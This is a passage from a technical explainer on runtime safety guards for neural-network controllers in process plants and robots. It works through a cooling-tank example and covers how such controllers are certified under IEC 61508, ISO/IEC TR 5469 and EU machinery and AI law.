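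x + 3 − 0.5u + 6 ≤ 60

In general, the decision module computes all the states the plant could pass through during the next control period under the network's command, and all the states it could pass through if the backup took over at the end of that period. If either set contains a hazard, the backup takes over immediately. The recovery must also end somewhere the backup can hold the plant indefinitely.

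This rule keeps the plant safe by induction. The plant starts in a recoverable state, and the decision module lets the network act only after verifying that a recovery will be available one period later. If the next check fails, the backup starts that recovery. The argument uses the plant equations and the backup, but requires no assumptions about the network.

A simpler rule is to assume the worst case regardless of the command. The tank can gain at most 3 degrees in a minute, so the backup takes over whenever the temperature is above 51. This rule is easier to check but switches to the backup more often than necessary. For example, at 53 degrees with the main fan at full speed, the tank is already cooling, but the rule would still start the emergency fan.

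Uncertainty lowers the threshold further. If a disturbance can add 0.4 degrees a minute, the simpler rule has to switch to the backup above 49.8 degrees. If the thermometer can also read 2 degrees low, the rule has to switch above 47.8 degrees. The backup would then control a tank that starts at 50 degrees from the beginning.

In the traditional design, the backup stays in control forever after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives control back to the network and retrains it during operation to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. The temperature for returning control should be lower than the one for switching to the backup, or the emergency fan could keep starting and stopping. Retraining does not invalidate the safety proof, because the proof does not rely on the network.

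The backup doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network or another controller that is hard to verify. In its case study on groups of F-16s, the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

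### Replacing, masking and correcting

A guard can do more than switch to a backup. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes guards that replace an unsafe command, guards that let the network choose only from safe commands, and guards that change an unsafe command to the nearest safe one.

The tank in this example has its original fan, which responds at once. At 58.5 degrees the fan has to run at 3 or more to keep the tank at or below 60 for the next minute, but a faulty network outputs a command to turn it off.

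| Guard | What it does | Fan setting |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | Hands control to the backup | 10 |
| Masking | Removes settings below 3 before the network chooses | The network's favourite from 3 to 10 |
| Filtering | Finds the safe setting closest to the network's | 3 |

Masking is often called shielding, though researchers also use that word for the other two kinds of guard. Masking suits networks that score a list of options. The job scheduler Decima already works this way. Masking is harder to apply to a robot arm, whose safe movements form a complicated continuous set.

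A barrier-function filter solves a small optimisation problem before each command:

minimise (u − u_N)²

subject to B(x') ≤ (1 − γ) · B(x) and 0 ≤ u ≤ 10

Here u_N is the network's command, x' is the next state, and B is a barrier function, which is zero or negative in safe states. The constant γ is above 0 and at most 1. For the tank, B = x − 60, and the first constraint becomes

u ≥ 6 − 2γ(60 − x)

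With γ = 1, this is the earlier requirement u ≥ 2(x − 57), which gives 3 at 58.5 degrees. With γ = 0.5, it becomes u ≥ x − 54, which gives 4.5. The filter also starts earlier, at 54 degrees instead of 57, so the correction is more gradual. If the network's command exceeds the minimum, the filter does not change it.

The problem may have no solution. If the incoming heat doubles to 6 degrees a minute, a tank at 59.5 degrees needs a fan setting of 11, but the fan only goes up to 10. Engineers therefore have to prove in advance that every safe state has a permitted command. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes two other difficulties with an earlier filter for robot arms. The filter's guarantee holds only if the solver finds an exact solution in the time available, and the constraints are hard to write when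 the obstacle is a person.

### Robots near people

Thumm and Althoff let a robot arm make a movement only if it can still stop before a person could reach it. A network chooses a new target position for the arm's six joints five times a second, and a guard checks the movement 250 times a second. At each check, the guard plans one more short step towards the target, followed by a full stop. It then computes everywhere the arm and the person could be until the arm has stopped, assuming that no part of the person moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the two regions do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the stop that the guard verified at the previous check.

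Each check took 0.5 milliseconds on average, well within the 4 milliseconds available. A joint at full speed needs a little over 0.2 seconds to stop at the braking limits used, and a person moving at 2 metres per second covers about 45 centimetres in that time.

The simulated tests of the guard used a motion-capture recording of a person who walks to a table and works with a wrench. Each training run lasted 6,000 episodes, and the person's position and starting time varied. In one experiment the arm had to reach random targets, and in the other the person blocked the shortest path.

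| Experiment | Collisions without guard | Dangerous collisions with guard | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | About 20% of episodes | None | About 65% | About 65% |
| Person in the way | About 25% late in training | None | Did not learn to reach the target | Learned to go round the person |

The guard didn't lower the final success rate, although the unguarded network learned slightly faster with random targets. In about 10% of the guarded episodes with random targets, the person walked into the stopped arm, which the researchers count as safe. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

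The absence of collisions adds little to the proof because there was only one recorded motion. The proof's assumptions matter more: the person must stay below the speed limit, the sensors must locate every joint within a known error, and the arm must follow its planned path exactly. The researchers note that other methods can allow for tracking errors.

Frequent stops slow the work and strain the machine. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the guard intervened in 2.5% of the network's decisions in a similar task, or ten times per 400-decision episode. They reduced this to about 0.25% by checking each whole movement in advance. If the movement might trigger a stop, the program tries random alternatives or looks for a safe position nearby. Performance did not drop when the program used random alternatives,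 and dropped only slightly when it used nearby positions.

A more obvious remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever the guard intervenes. On a simpler navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the network avoid interventions but perform the task worse.

Stopping before every possible contact is also stricter than necessary. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) allows contact if the arm's energy is too low to injure the body part it might touch. The limit depends on whether the arm could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of itself. According to experiments the paper cites, a person who can move freely can safely withstand up to 20 times more force than one who is trapped. The paper reports much better performance than with earlier guards.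 But this guard needs a map of every surface that could trap someone, and it assumes that people do not move into the arm in a way that would hurt them. It also assumes a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, not 2, although both papers cite the same standard.

### A neural guard on a factory floor

In a factory trial, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, 2026) used a neural network to guard a two-armed robot working without a fence on a motor production line. The robot inserted and soldered the cables of 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes. A laser scanner monitored the surroundings, and the network estimated which parts of the space were occupied. The robot stopped if more than 0.1% of the inner zone was occupied, and slowed to 70% of normal speed if only the outer zone was occupied.

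A motor took 159 seconds without safety pauses, but the average over the whole run was 172 seconds. Pauses and slowdowns for people, together with other interruptions, added about 8% to the time per motor.

The trial is good evidence that such a cell can be productive, but weak evidence that the guard is safe. Even if the guard never missed a person, 5 hours and 10 minutes without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less often than about once every 1.7 hours. The team, all employees of the robot's manufacturer, calls the guard a research prototype, not a certified safety system. A neural guard also needs the same kind of verification as a neural controller, since someone has to show that it detects people reliably.

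### Checking proofs during operation

A guard can also limit its check of a safety certificate to the states the plant could soon reach. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that doesn't need access to the controller's internals. From the current state and the known limits on the commands, it computes a cone of states the system could reach. If the cone touches an unsafe state, the monitor finds the edge of the barrier function's safe set inside the cone and checks the certificate's conditions there. If the conditions don't hold, it raises an alarm.

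The monitor must look far enough ahead to cover two readings plus the time the emergency response takes. For the tank with the emergency fan, that is four minutes. Each check must also finish before the next reading.

They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, which received a command every 0.1 seconds. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. But the guarantee depends on the slowest check, and they warn that checks near the edge of the safe set can take longer.

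The monitor raised no alarms in 323 runs for two certificates that had already passed a full verification. For a third, which the full verification could not settle in two hours, it raised alarms in 5 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. An alarm means that the certificate fails somewhere in the cone, but the satellite may never reach that part. The experiment did not measure how many alarms were unnecessary for this reason.

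Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, used reachability analysis in a similar way on a simulated Turtlebot. They trained its network in an area without obstacles and then added some. Every 0.2 seconds, a verifier computed where the network would take the robot. If the predicted path overlapped an obstacle, a simple controller steered the robot around it, and the network resumed control once its path was clear.

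Looking further ahead made the guard more cautious. With 10 verification steps, the backup was in control 27% of the time and the task took about 78 seconds. With 30 steps, these figures rose to 32% and 89 seconds. Longer calculations could also miss the 0.2-second deadline. The study did not count false alarms and assumed that the backup was safe, so it shows that a verifier can run fast enough to guide a slow robot, but not that the robot is safe.

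### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these guards depend on a model of the plant or its surroundings. A detector for unfamiliar conditions warns when the model, or the network's training data, may no longer apply. The simplest detector checks whether each reading is within its range in the training data. Others measure how far a combination of readings is from that data, or compare the plant's behaviour with the model's prediction.

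Comparing the measured temperature with the predicted one can reveal a fault while the temperature still looks normal. In the tank, the difference normally stays between −0.3 and 0.4 degrees. If the fan wears out slowly, the difference exceeds 0.4 degrees once the fan has lost about an eighth of its power, long before the tank overheats.

In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes comparing the safety margins recorded in training with those recorded during operation. A change could point to unknown conditions or a growing risk. The paper outlines this as a research challenge and reports no measurements.

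Reducing a detector's false alarms can delay its true ones. At one reading a minute, a detector that wrongly flags one reading in a thousand raises about 526 false alarms a year. Requiring three flagged readings in a row almost eliminates false alarms if the errors are independent, but it delays a true alarm by two minutes, in which the tank could warm by 6 degrees. Errors caused by the weather are not independent, so engineers have to measure the false alarm rate and the delay on the plant.

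Unfamiliar inputs also aren't always unsafe. A tank at 10 degrees may be outside the training data and still be in no danger of overheating. But the notch at 44.5 degrees is in the middle of the normal range, so a detector that checks only the inputs would not flag it.

### When the guard fails with the network

A correct guard can still fail if it shares a sensor with the network. If the thermometer sticks at 36 degrees, the network keeps the fan at 6 and the filter does not intervene. If the incoming heat then rises from 3 to 5 degrees a minute, the tank reaches 60 degrees in twelve minutes. A second thermometer of a different type would expose the fault. In the factory trial, the robot's task networks used cameras and the guard used a laser scanner, so one faulty camera would not have affected both.

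The guard and the network can also share a computer, a power supply or the equipment they control. Switching to a backup doesn't help if both controllers use the same broken fan. A mistake in the plant equations can be just as serious, because the guard may then approve an impossible recovery.

Some systems also have no state in which they are always safe. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in the air. In one of the navigation tasks used by Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, a button could become forbidden while the robot was touching it. Stopping did not prevent a violation, so they left the rule against touching forbidden buttons out of the guard.

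### Why process plants keep a separate safety system

Process plants usually have a safety instrumented system that works independently of the normal controller. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it moves the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. For the tank, it could be a second thermometer and a relay that shuts off the incoming heat, which would work even if the network, the filter and the fan all failed. The interlocks that stayed active at Yokkaichi served a similar purpose.

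Independence has a large effect on the accident rate. If the tank approaches its limit once a year and the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand, an accident happens about once in a thousand years. But if one in a hundred of those approaches has a cause that also disables the safety system, accidents happen about once every 91 years.

A separate system is also easier to maintain. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the safety system, as long as the new network doesn't introduce new hazards. A limit on one temperature is also much easier to test than a program that predicts reachable sets.

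### What remains to be proved about the network

If the guard covers a hazard completely, engineers do not have to prove that the network avoids that hazard. They still have to show that the network cannot interfere with the guard, for example by using up the guard's processor time or overwriting its memory. The guard must also treat a late or missing command as unsafe.

The network affects how often the plant needs protection. If a poor network pushes the tank towards its limit every month instead of every year, the accident rate rises twelvefold with the same safety system. Engineers therefore still need to measure how often the network triggers the guard under realistic conditions.

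Mitsch suggests checking the network in advance against the condition the guard enforces, as Teuber and colleagues did with control envelopes. If the network passes, the guard should never have to intervene as long as the model holds. If it fails, the counterexamples show where the network needs the guard.

A guard also doesn't ensure that the system completes its task, because the network and its backup controller may keep undoing each other's progress. Nor does it cover hazards missing from its specification, so engineers have to protect against those separately or prove that the network avoids them.

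## Certifying the controller

A safety engineer who has proofs, test results and a guard still has to convince an assessor that they are enough. The assessor judges them against a standard. For most industrial control equipment, this is IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels, or an industry-specific standard derived from it.

### What an assessor checks

Work under IEC 61508 begins with a hazard analysis. Engineers list what can go wrong, estimate how often it could happen and how severe it would be, and decide which hazards need a safety function and at what integrity level. For the tank, the hazard is overheating, and the safety function could be a relay that shuts off the incoming heat.

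The engineers then turn each safety function into software requirements and link every requirement to the relevant design, code and tests. They record these links in both directions, which is called traceability, so that an assessor can find the code that implements a requirement or the requirement behind a line of code. The 61508 Association (2023) publishes a template that assessors use with the software part of the standard to manage this work.

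People who didn't write the program also have to check it. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, recommends an independent body for this, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues split their work for GSI among three separate teams. They add that a formal proof helps operators show the authorities how much effort they have made. IEC 62061, the standard for control systems on machinery, also requires independence in verifying and validating software (IEC, 2026).

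### Where trained weights break the chain

In an ordinary fan program, the line "if x > 40 then u := 10" implements the requirement that the fan run at full speed above 40 degrees. A trained network has no such line, because all its weights contribute to meeting every requirement.

The code around the weights is easy to trace but reveals little about the network's behavior. IEC 61508 includes full branch coverage among its techniques, where the tests take every branch of the program at least once. The only branches in the fan network's code are its ReLUs, so branch coverage, like neuron coverage, can reach 100% even if the tests miss the notch at 44.5 degrees.

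Sometimes the first link is missing too, because nobody can write the requirement precisely. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, gives the example of a requirement to detect all pedestrians on a road, which leaves unclear whether the developers considered a person in a wheelchair. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the full text.) Requirements for controllers are easier to write precisely because they are mostly limits on physical quantities.

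Engineers can rebuild the chain by tracing requirements to proved properties instead of lines of code. For the tank, it would run from the hazard to the 60-degree limit, then to a property of the network, the verifier's result, the exact network file and the program on the controller. Retraining changes the file, so every later link needs new evidence. TR 5469 recommends planning for this during development, with a protocol that defines which events may change the model and what engineers must then do.

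### The general standard and its revision

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. In 2019, Zhang and Li concluded that it could not be used to verify neural network controllers, because it did not recommend AI techniques. The AI entry in its tables is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which means using AI to correct faults in a running system. That is a much narrower use than control by a trained network, so the 2010 edition probably omits neural network controllers rather than forbidding them.

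TR 5469 fills part of the gap. It offers guidance, not mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for class I. Class II also needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known methods make up for what the existing standards lack.

The class depends on how well engineers can understand and check the model. The two-neuron fan rule belongs in class I because an engineer chose every weight. A deep network usually belongs in class II or III, even though the software libraries that run it may be in class I. Under TR 5469, engineers may also treat a trained model as class I after analysing its weights. A network like CERN's, with only 273,921 possible inputs, might qualify if it passed every test.

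The report also grades how the AI technology is used.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, making decisions | A network decides when to shut off the heat |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making decisions | A network checks the safety thermometer for faults |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system that makes decisions | An AI tool writes the shut-off program |
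| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system that doesn't make decisions | An AI tool writes a program that checks the thermometer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network sets the fan, which affects how often the shut-off has to act |
| D | No effect on the safety function | A network on an isolated computer predicts energy bills |

At level D, existing standards are enough for a network of any class. At every other level, a class II network needs a set of requirements chosen for the case, and a class III network has no recognised route to certification. A network that sets the fan is at level C, so these limits apply even if the plant owner keeps it outside the safety function. The scheme also allows learning during operation only at level D. The Neural Simplex design, which retrains its network while the plant runs, would not fit the scheme unless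 its engineers could show that the network has no effect on the safety function.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. The draft scope of its first part, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I software, and class II software when used with a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The BSI draft of the software part differs slightly because it also mentions class III. According to a note in the first part, integrity levels can apply to hardware that runs software of any class, so a "SIL 3" label on a product may cover the computer but not the neural network running on it.

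IEC lists the first part as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The new edition introduces levels of independence for safety assurance and more detailed requirements for people's competence. Voting on the software part is due to close the same day. According to IEC, the software part clarifies the role of formal methods in every phase, adds requirements for regression testing (repeating old tests after a change) and sets new requirements for offline tools. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition.

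The requirements for tools matter more for networks than for ordinary programs. The 2010 edition already separates tools that can put an error into the product, such as compilers, from tools that can only fail to reveal one, such as test software. By that logic, the training software and the program that converts the network to PLC code belong with the compilers, and a network verifier belongs with the test software. Few of these tools were developed with safety assessment in mind.

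The first part of TS 22440 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and for AI used to develop safety functions (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*). BSI describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The third part, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*). The route for class II networks may therefore be incomplete when the new edition of IEC 61508 appears.

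### Process plants and robots

Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511 does not address neural networks in safety instrumented systems. In February 2026, the IEC 61511 set on sale still consisted of parts from 2016 to 2020 (IEC, 2026), so the new edition of the general standard will arrive before any matching change for process plants.

When a network is part of the normal control system, as at Yokkaichi, IEC 61511 limits how reliable engineers may assume that system to be. Unless they develop it as a safety system, they may not assume that it causes dangerous demands less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The same limit applies to PID controllers. A proof about the network may make the plant safer, but it doesn't allow the owner to install a weaker shut-off.

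Industrial robot makers follow ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It relies on IEC 62061 and a related standard, ISO 13849, for the reliability of safety functions such as stopping when a person comes close. TR 5469 notes that established safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. This favours designs like Thumm and Althoff's, in which a network sets the arm's targets and an ordinary program checks whether each movement is safe, because engineers can assess that program by the usual rules.

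### Cars and aircraft

Road vehicles have a more developed scheme. ISO 26262, their main functional safety standard, requires a safety case, which is an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows the vehicle satisfies them. ISO/PAS 8800 extends this to AI. The ISO draft's contents list includes chapters on applying ISO 26262 to AI systems and on fitting that work into the whole vehicle's safety activities, as well as an example architecture. Industrial engineers can borrow this structure, but they may have to bear the full cost of the evidence for a one-off distillation column, whereas a car maker can spread it over a million identical vehicles.

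DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, already had a supplement on formal methods, which use proofs to check software, that covers every stage of development. For trained models, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance based on what it calls learning assurance, a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model that takes the place of tracing requirements to code. The guidance covers models that engineers freeze before approval, and its 2024 issue is limited to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation systems that use trained models.

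### European law

Standards are usually voluntary, but manufacturers that sell machinery in the European Union must comply with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. They will need an outside body to assess the conformity of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a machine has such a system built in, this requirement covers only that system.

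The wording can be read to include or exclude frozen networks, whose behaviour came from machine learning but doesn't evolve after the sale. A manufacturer that wants to avoid an outside assessment has a reason to prefer the narrower reading, which excludes them, but should get advice before relying on it.

The regulation also has rules for self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A guard that limits a robot arm's movements would be a natural way to meet the first rule.

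The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The 2026 Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For safety components of regulated products, the date is August 2028. Lawmakers argued over whether machinery should come under the AI Act directly or only through the Machinery Regulation, so a manufacturer needs to check the amended text before planning for August 2028. The Machinery Regulation applies more than 18 months before that date in any case.

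### Which evidence counts

TR 5469 evaluates whether each technique in the software part of IEC 61508 works for AI, and finds most of them applicable. The last column of the table lists what engineers still have to agree on with their assessor.

| Evidence | Use for a trained model | Still to be agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Possible in part, hardly for a whole AI system | Which verifiers to trust |
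| Boundary tests and process simulation | Applicable | How many tests are enough |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a specified test set | Whether the test set matches the plant's use |
| Full branch coverage | Applicable to the code, but less informative | How to measure coverage of the inputs |
| Coding rules | Applicable to libraries, very difficult for the model | What replaces them for weights |
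| A diverse monitor or backup | Possible, including a second network | How independent two networks are |
| Checks after a change | Applicable | Which proofs to repeat |

Fink and colleagues write that TR 5469 recommends formal methods for high-risk systems. The table's wording is more cautious, on the grounds that the code is too large to analyse as a whole. That reason applies better to a vision system than to a small controller, since network verifiers have settled every ACAS Xu property in the yearly competition.

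TR 5469 recommends that engineers who rely on simulation results check that the simulator suits the purpose, can reveal the faults in question, contains no programming errors and agrees with measurements. It accepts that statistical results may give engineers a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper limit, and that even the interval is valid only if the test data are similar to the data in operation.

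Zhang and Li compared the papers in their 2019 review with nine properties that IEC 61508 requires of software, in four phases of development. They found that researchers had concentrated on correctness, completeness, freedom from built-in faults and tolerance of faults.

Two of the gaps they found, in repeatability and test configurations, have since narrowed because VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same published problems. Defence against common-cause failures has received less attention. TR 5469 suggests training redundant networks with different teams, data, labelling rules and sensors, but engineers still have to show that the networks do not fail together. Two networks trained on the same simulator can share its errors even if their designs differ.

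### A safety case for the cooling fan

Suppose the tank has the original fan network on a PLC, and a separate thermometer and relay that shut off the heat at 58 degrees. The main claim is that the tank goes above 60 degrees, on average, at most once every 500 years.

The first step is to work out what the network must output. The incoming heat and the measured disturbance can warm the tank by 3.4 degrees a minute, so below 56.6 degrees any fan setting is safe until the next reading. At 60 degrees the fan has to remove all 3.4 degrees, which takes a setting of 6.8. The thermometer may read up to 2 degrees low but never high, so a tank at 56.6 degrees may give a reading of 54.6. The network therefore keeps the tank safe if it outputs at least 6.8 for every reading from 54.6 to 60. It outputs 10, which leaves a margin of 3.2 for rounding errors.

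| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Analysis by operators, process engineers and safety engineers | Someone in the group knows each cause | A hazard that nobody thought of |
| The network outputs at least 6.8 for readings from 54.6 to 60 | Proof by a network verifier | The verifier has no relevant bug | No agreed way to approve the verifier |
| These commands keep the tank at or below 60 degrees | Invariant proof covering one minute | The heat, thermometer error and fan stay within their limits | Wear, blockages and unusual weather |
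| The PLC's output is within 3.2 of the network's | Tests of all 55 readings on the PLC | The PLC rounds readings to a tenth and finishes on time | Later changes to the PLC's software |
| The tank needs the relay at most once a year | Search for failures in simulation, then plant records | Future use resembles past use | A new recipe or a retrained network |
| The shut-off fails in at most 2 of 1,000 demands | Component data, regular tests and analysis of common causes | Few causes affect both the fan and the shut-off | Little data on shared causes |

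The last two rows give the main claim of one accident in 500 years, because the shut-off faces one demand a year and fails on 2 in 1,000 demands. The three rows about the network, its commands and its code support the figure of one demand a year, but they cannot make up for a poor shut-off.

The network proof is the least necessary part of this case because the PLC can receive only 55 different readings between 54.6 and 60 degrees. Testing all of them on the device shows directly that every command in that range is at least 6.8. Exhaustive testing would be impossible for a network with six inputs, so the verifier's result would matter much more.

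Without the shut-off, the case would fail for a reason unrelated to the network. If the fan motor breaks down once every ten years, the tank would overheat each time, whatever the network commands. The search for failures should reveal this before anyone spends months on a proof.

### Certified and approved examples

Publicly documented certificates for neural networks that perform an industrial safety function by themselves are hard to find. ENEOS Materials officially adopted the Yokkaichi controller, but this was the plant owner's decision, not a certification, and the company kept the interlocks. The neural guard in the motor factory was a research prototype. The program that CERN verified for GSI is safety-critical but contains no neural network.

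Certificates exist for the software around a network. TR 5469 describes TensorRT as certified. This Nvidia tool turns a trained model into a program that runs efficiently. Such a certificate supports the claim that the program computes what the model specifies, but not that the model's outputs are safe.

The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of the MiniMed 670G, a device that delivers insulin automatically, isn't a precedent for neural networks. Zhang and Li mention the device as an AI-powered product, but its dosing algorithm is a form of PID control.

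### Inside or outside the safety function

Many safety engineers would keep neural networks out of safety functions, because a thermometer and a relay are cheap and assessors know how to judge them. TR 5469 similarly favors an architecture that tolerates a failure over relying only on a better model. It also describes separating the risk from the model as an alternative when engineers cannot build a reliable test.

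This approach has drawbacks. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on a network's output can restrict it so much that it merely imitates the limiter and no longer benefits the plant. A human supervisor can also add risks. In the report's example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully. Some systems, such as aircraft in flight, have no simple safe state that a relay could select.

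The case for assuring the network directly is strongest when the network has few inputs, fixed weights and an exact requirement. Engineers can then prove that it meets the requirement, test the code exhaustively and present evidence at least as strong as that for many ordinary programs. The class II route in the draft of IEC 61508 suggests that the standards committees accept this approach in principle for at least some networks.

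A small neural network controller rarely needs to be the safety function, because a simple limit on temperature or pressure can usually provide the protection. A network is most needed in that role where no simple alternative exists, such as when a camera has to recognise a person among moving machines. In such cases the requirement is vague, the network has thousands of inputs and the proofs are weakest. For a process plant in 2026, keeping the network outside the safety function is easier to justify, and direct proofs are most useful for reducing how often the safety system has to act.
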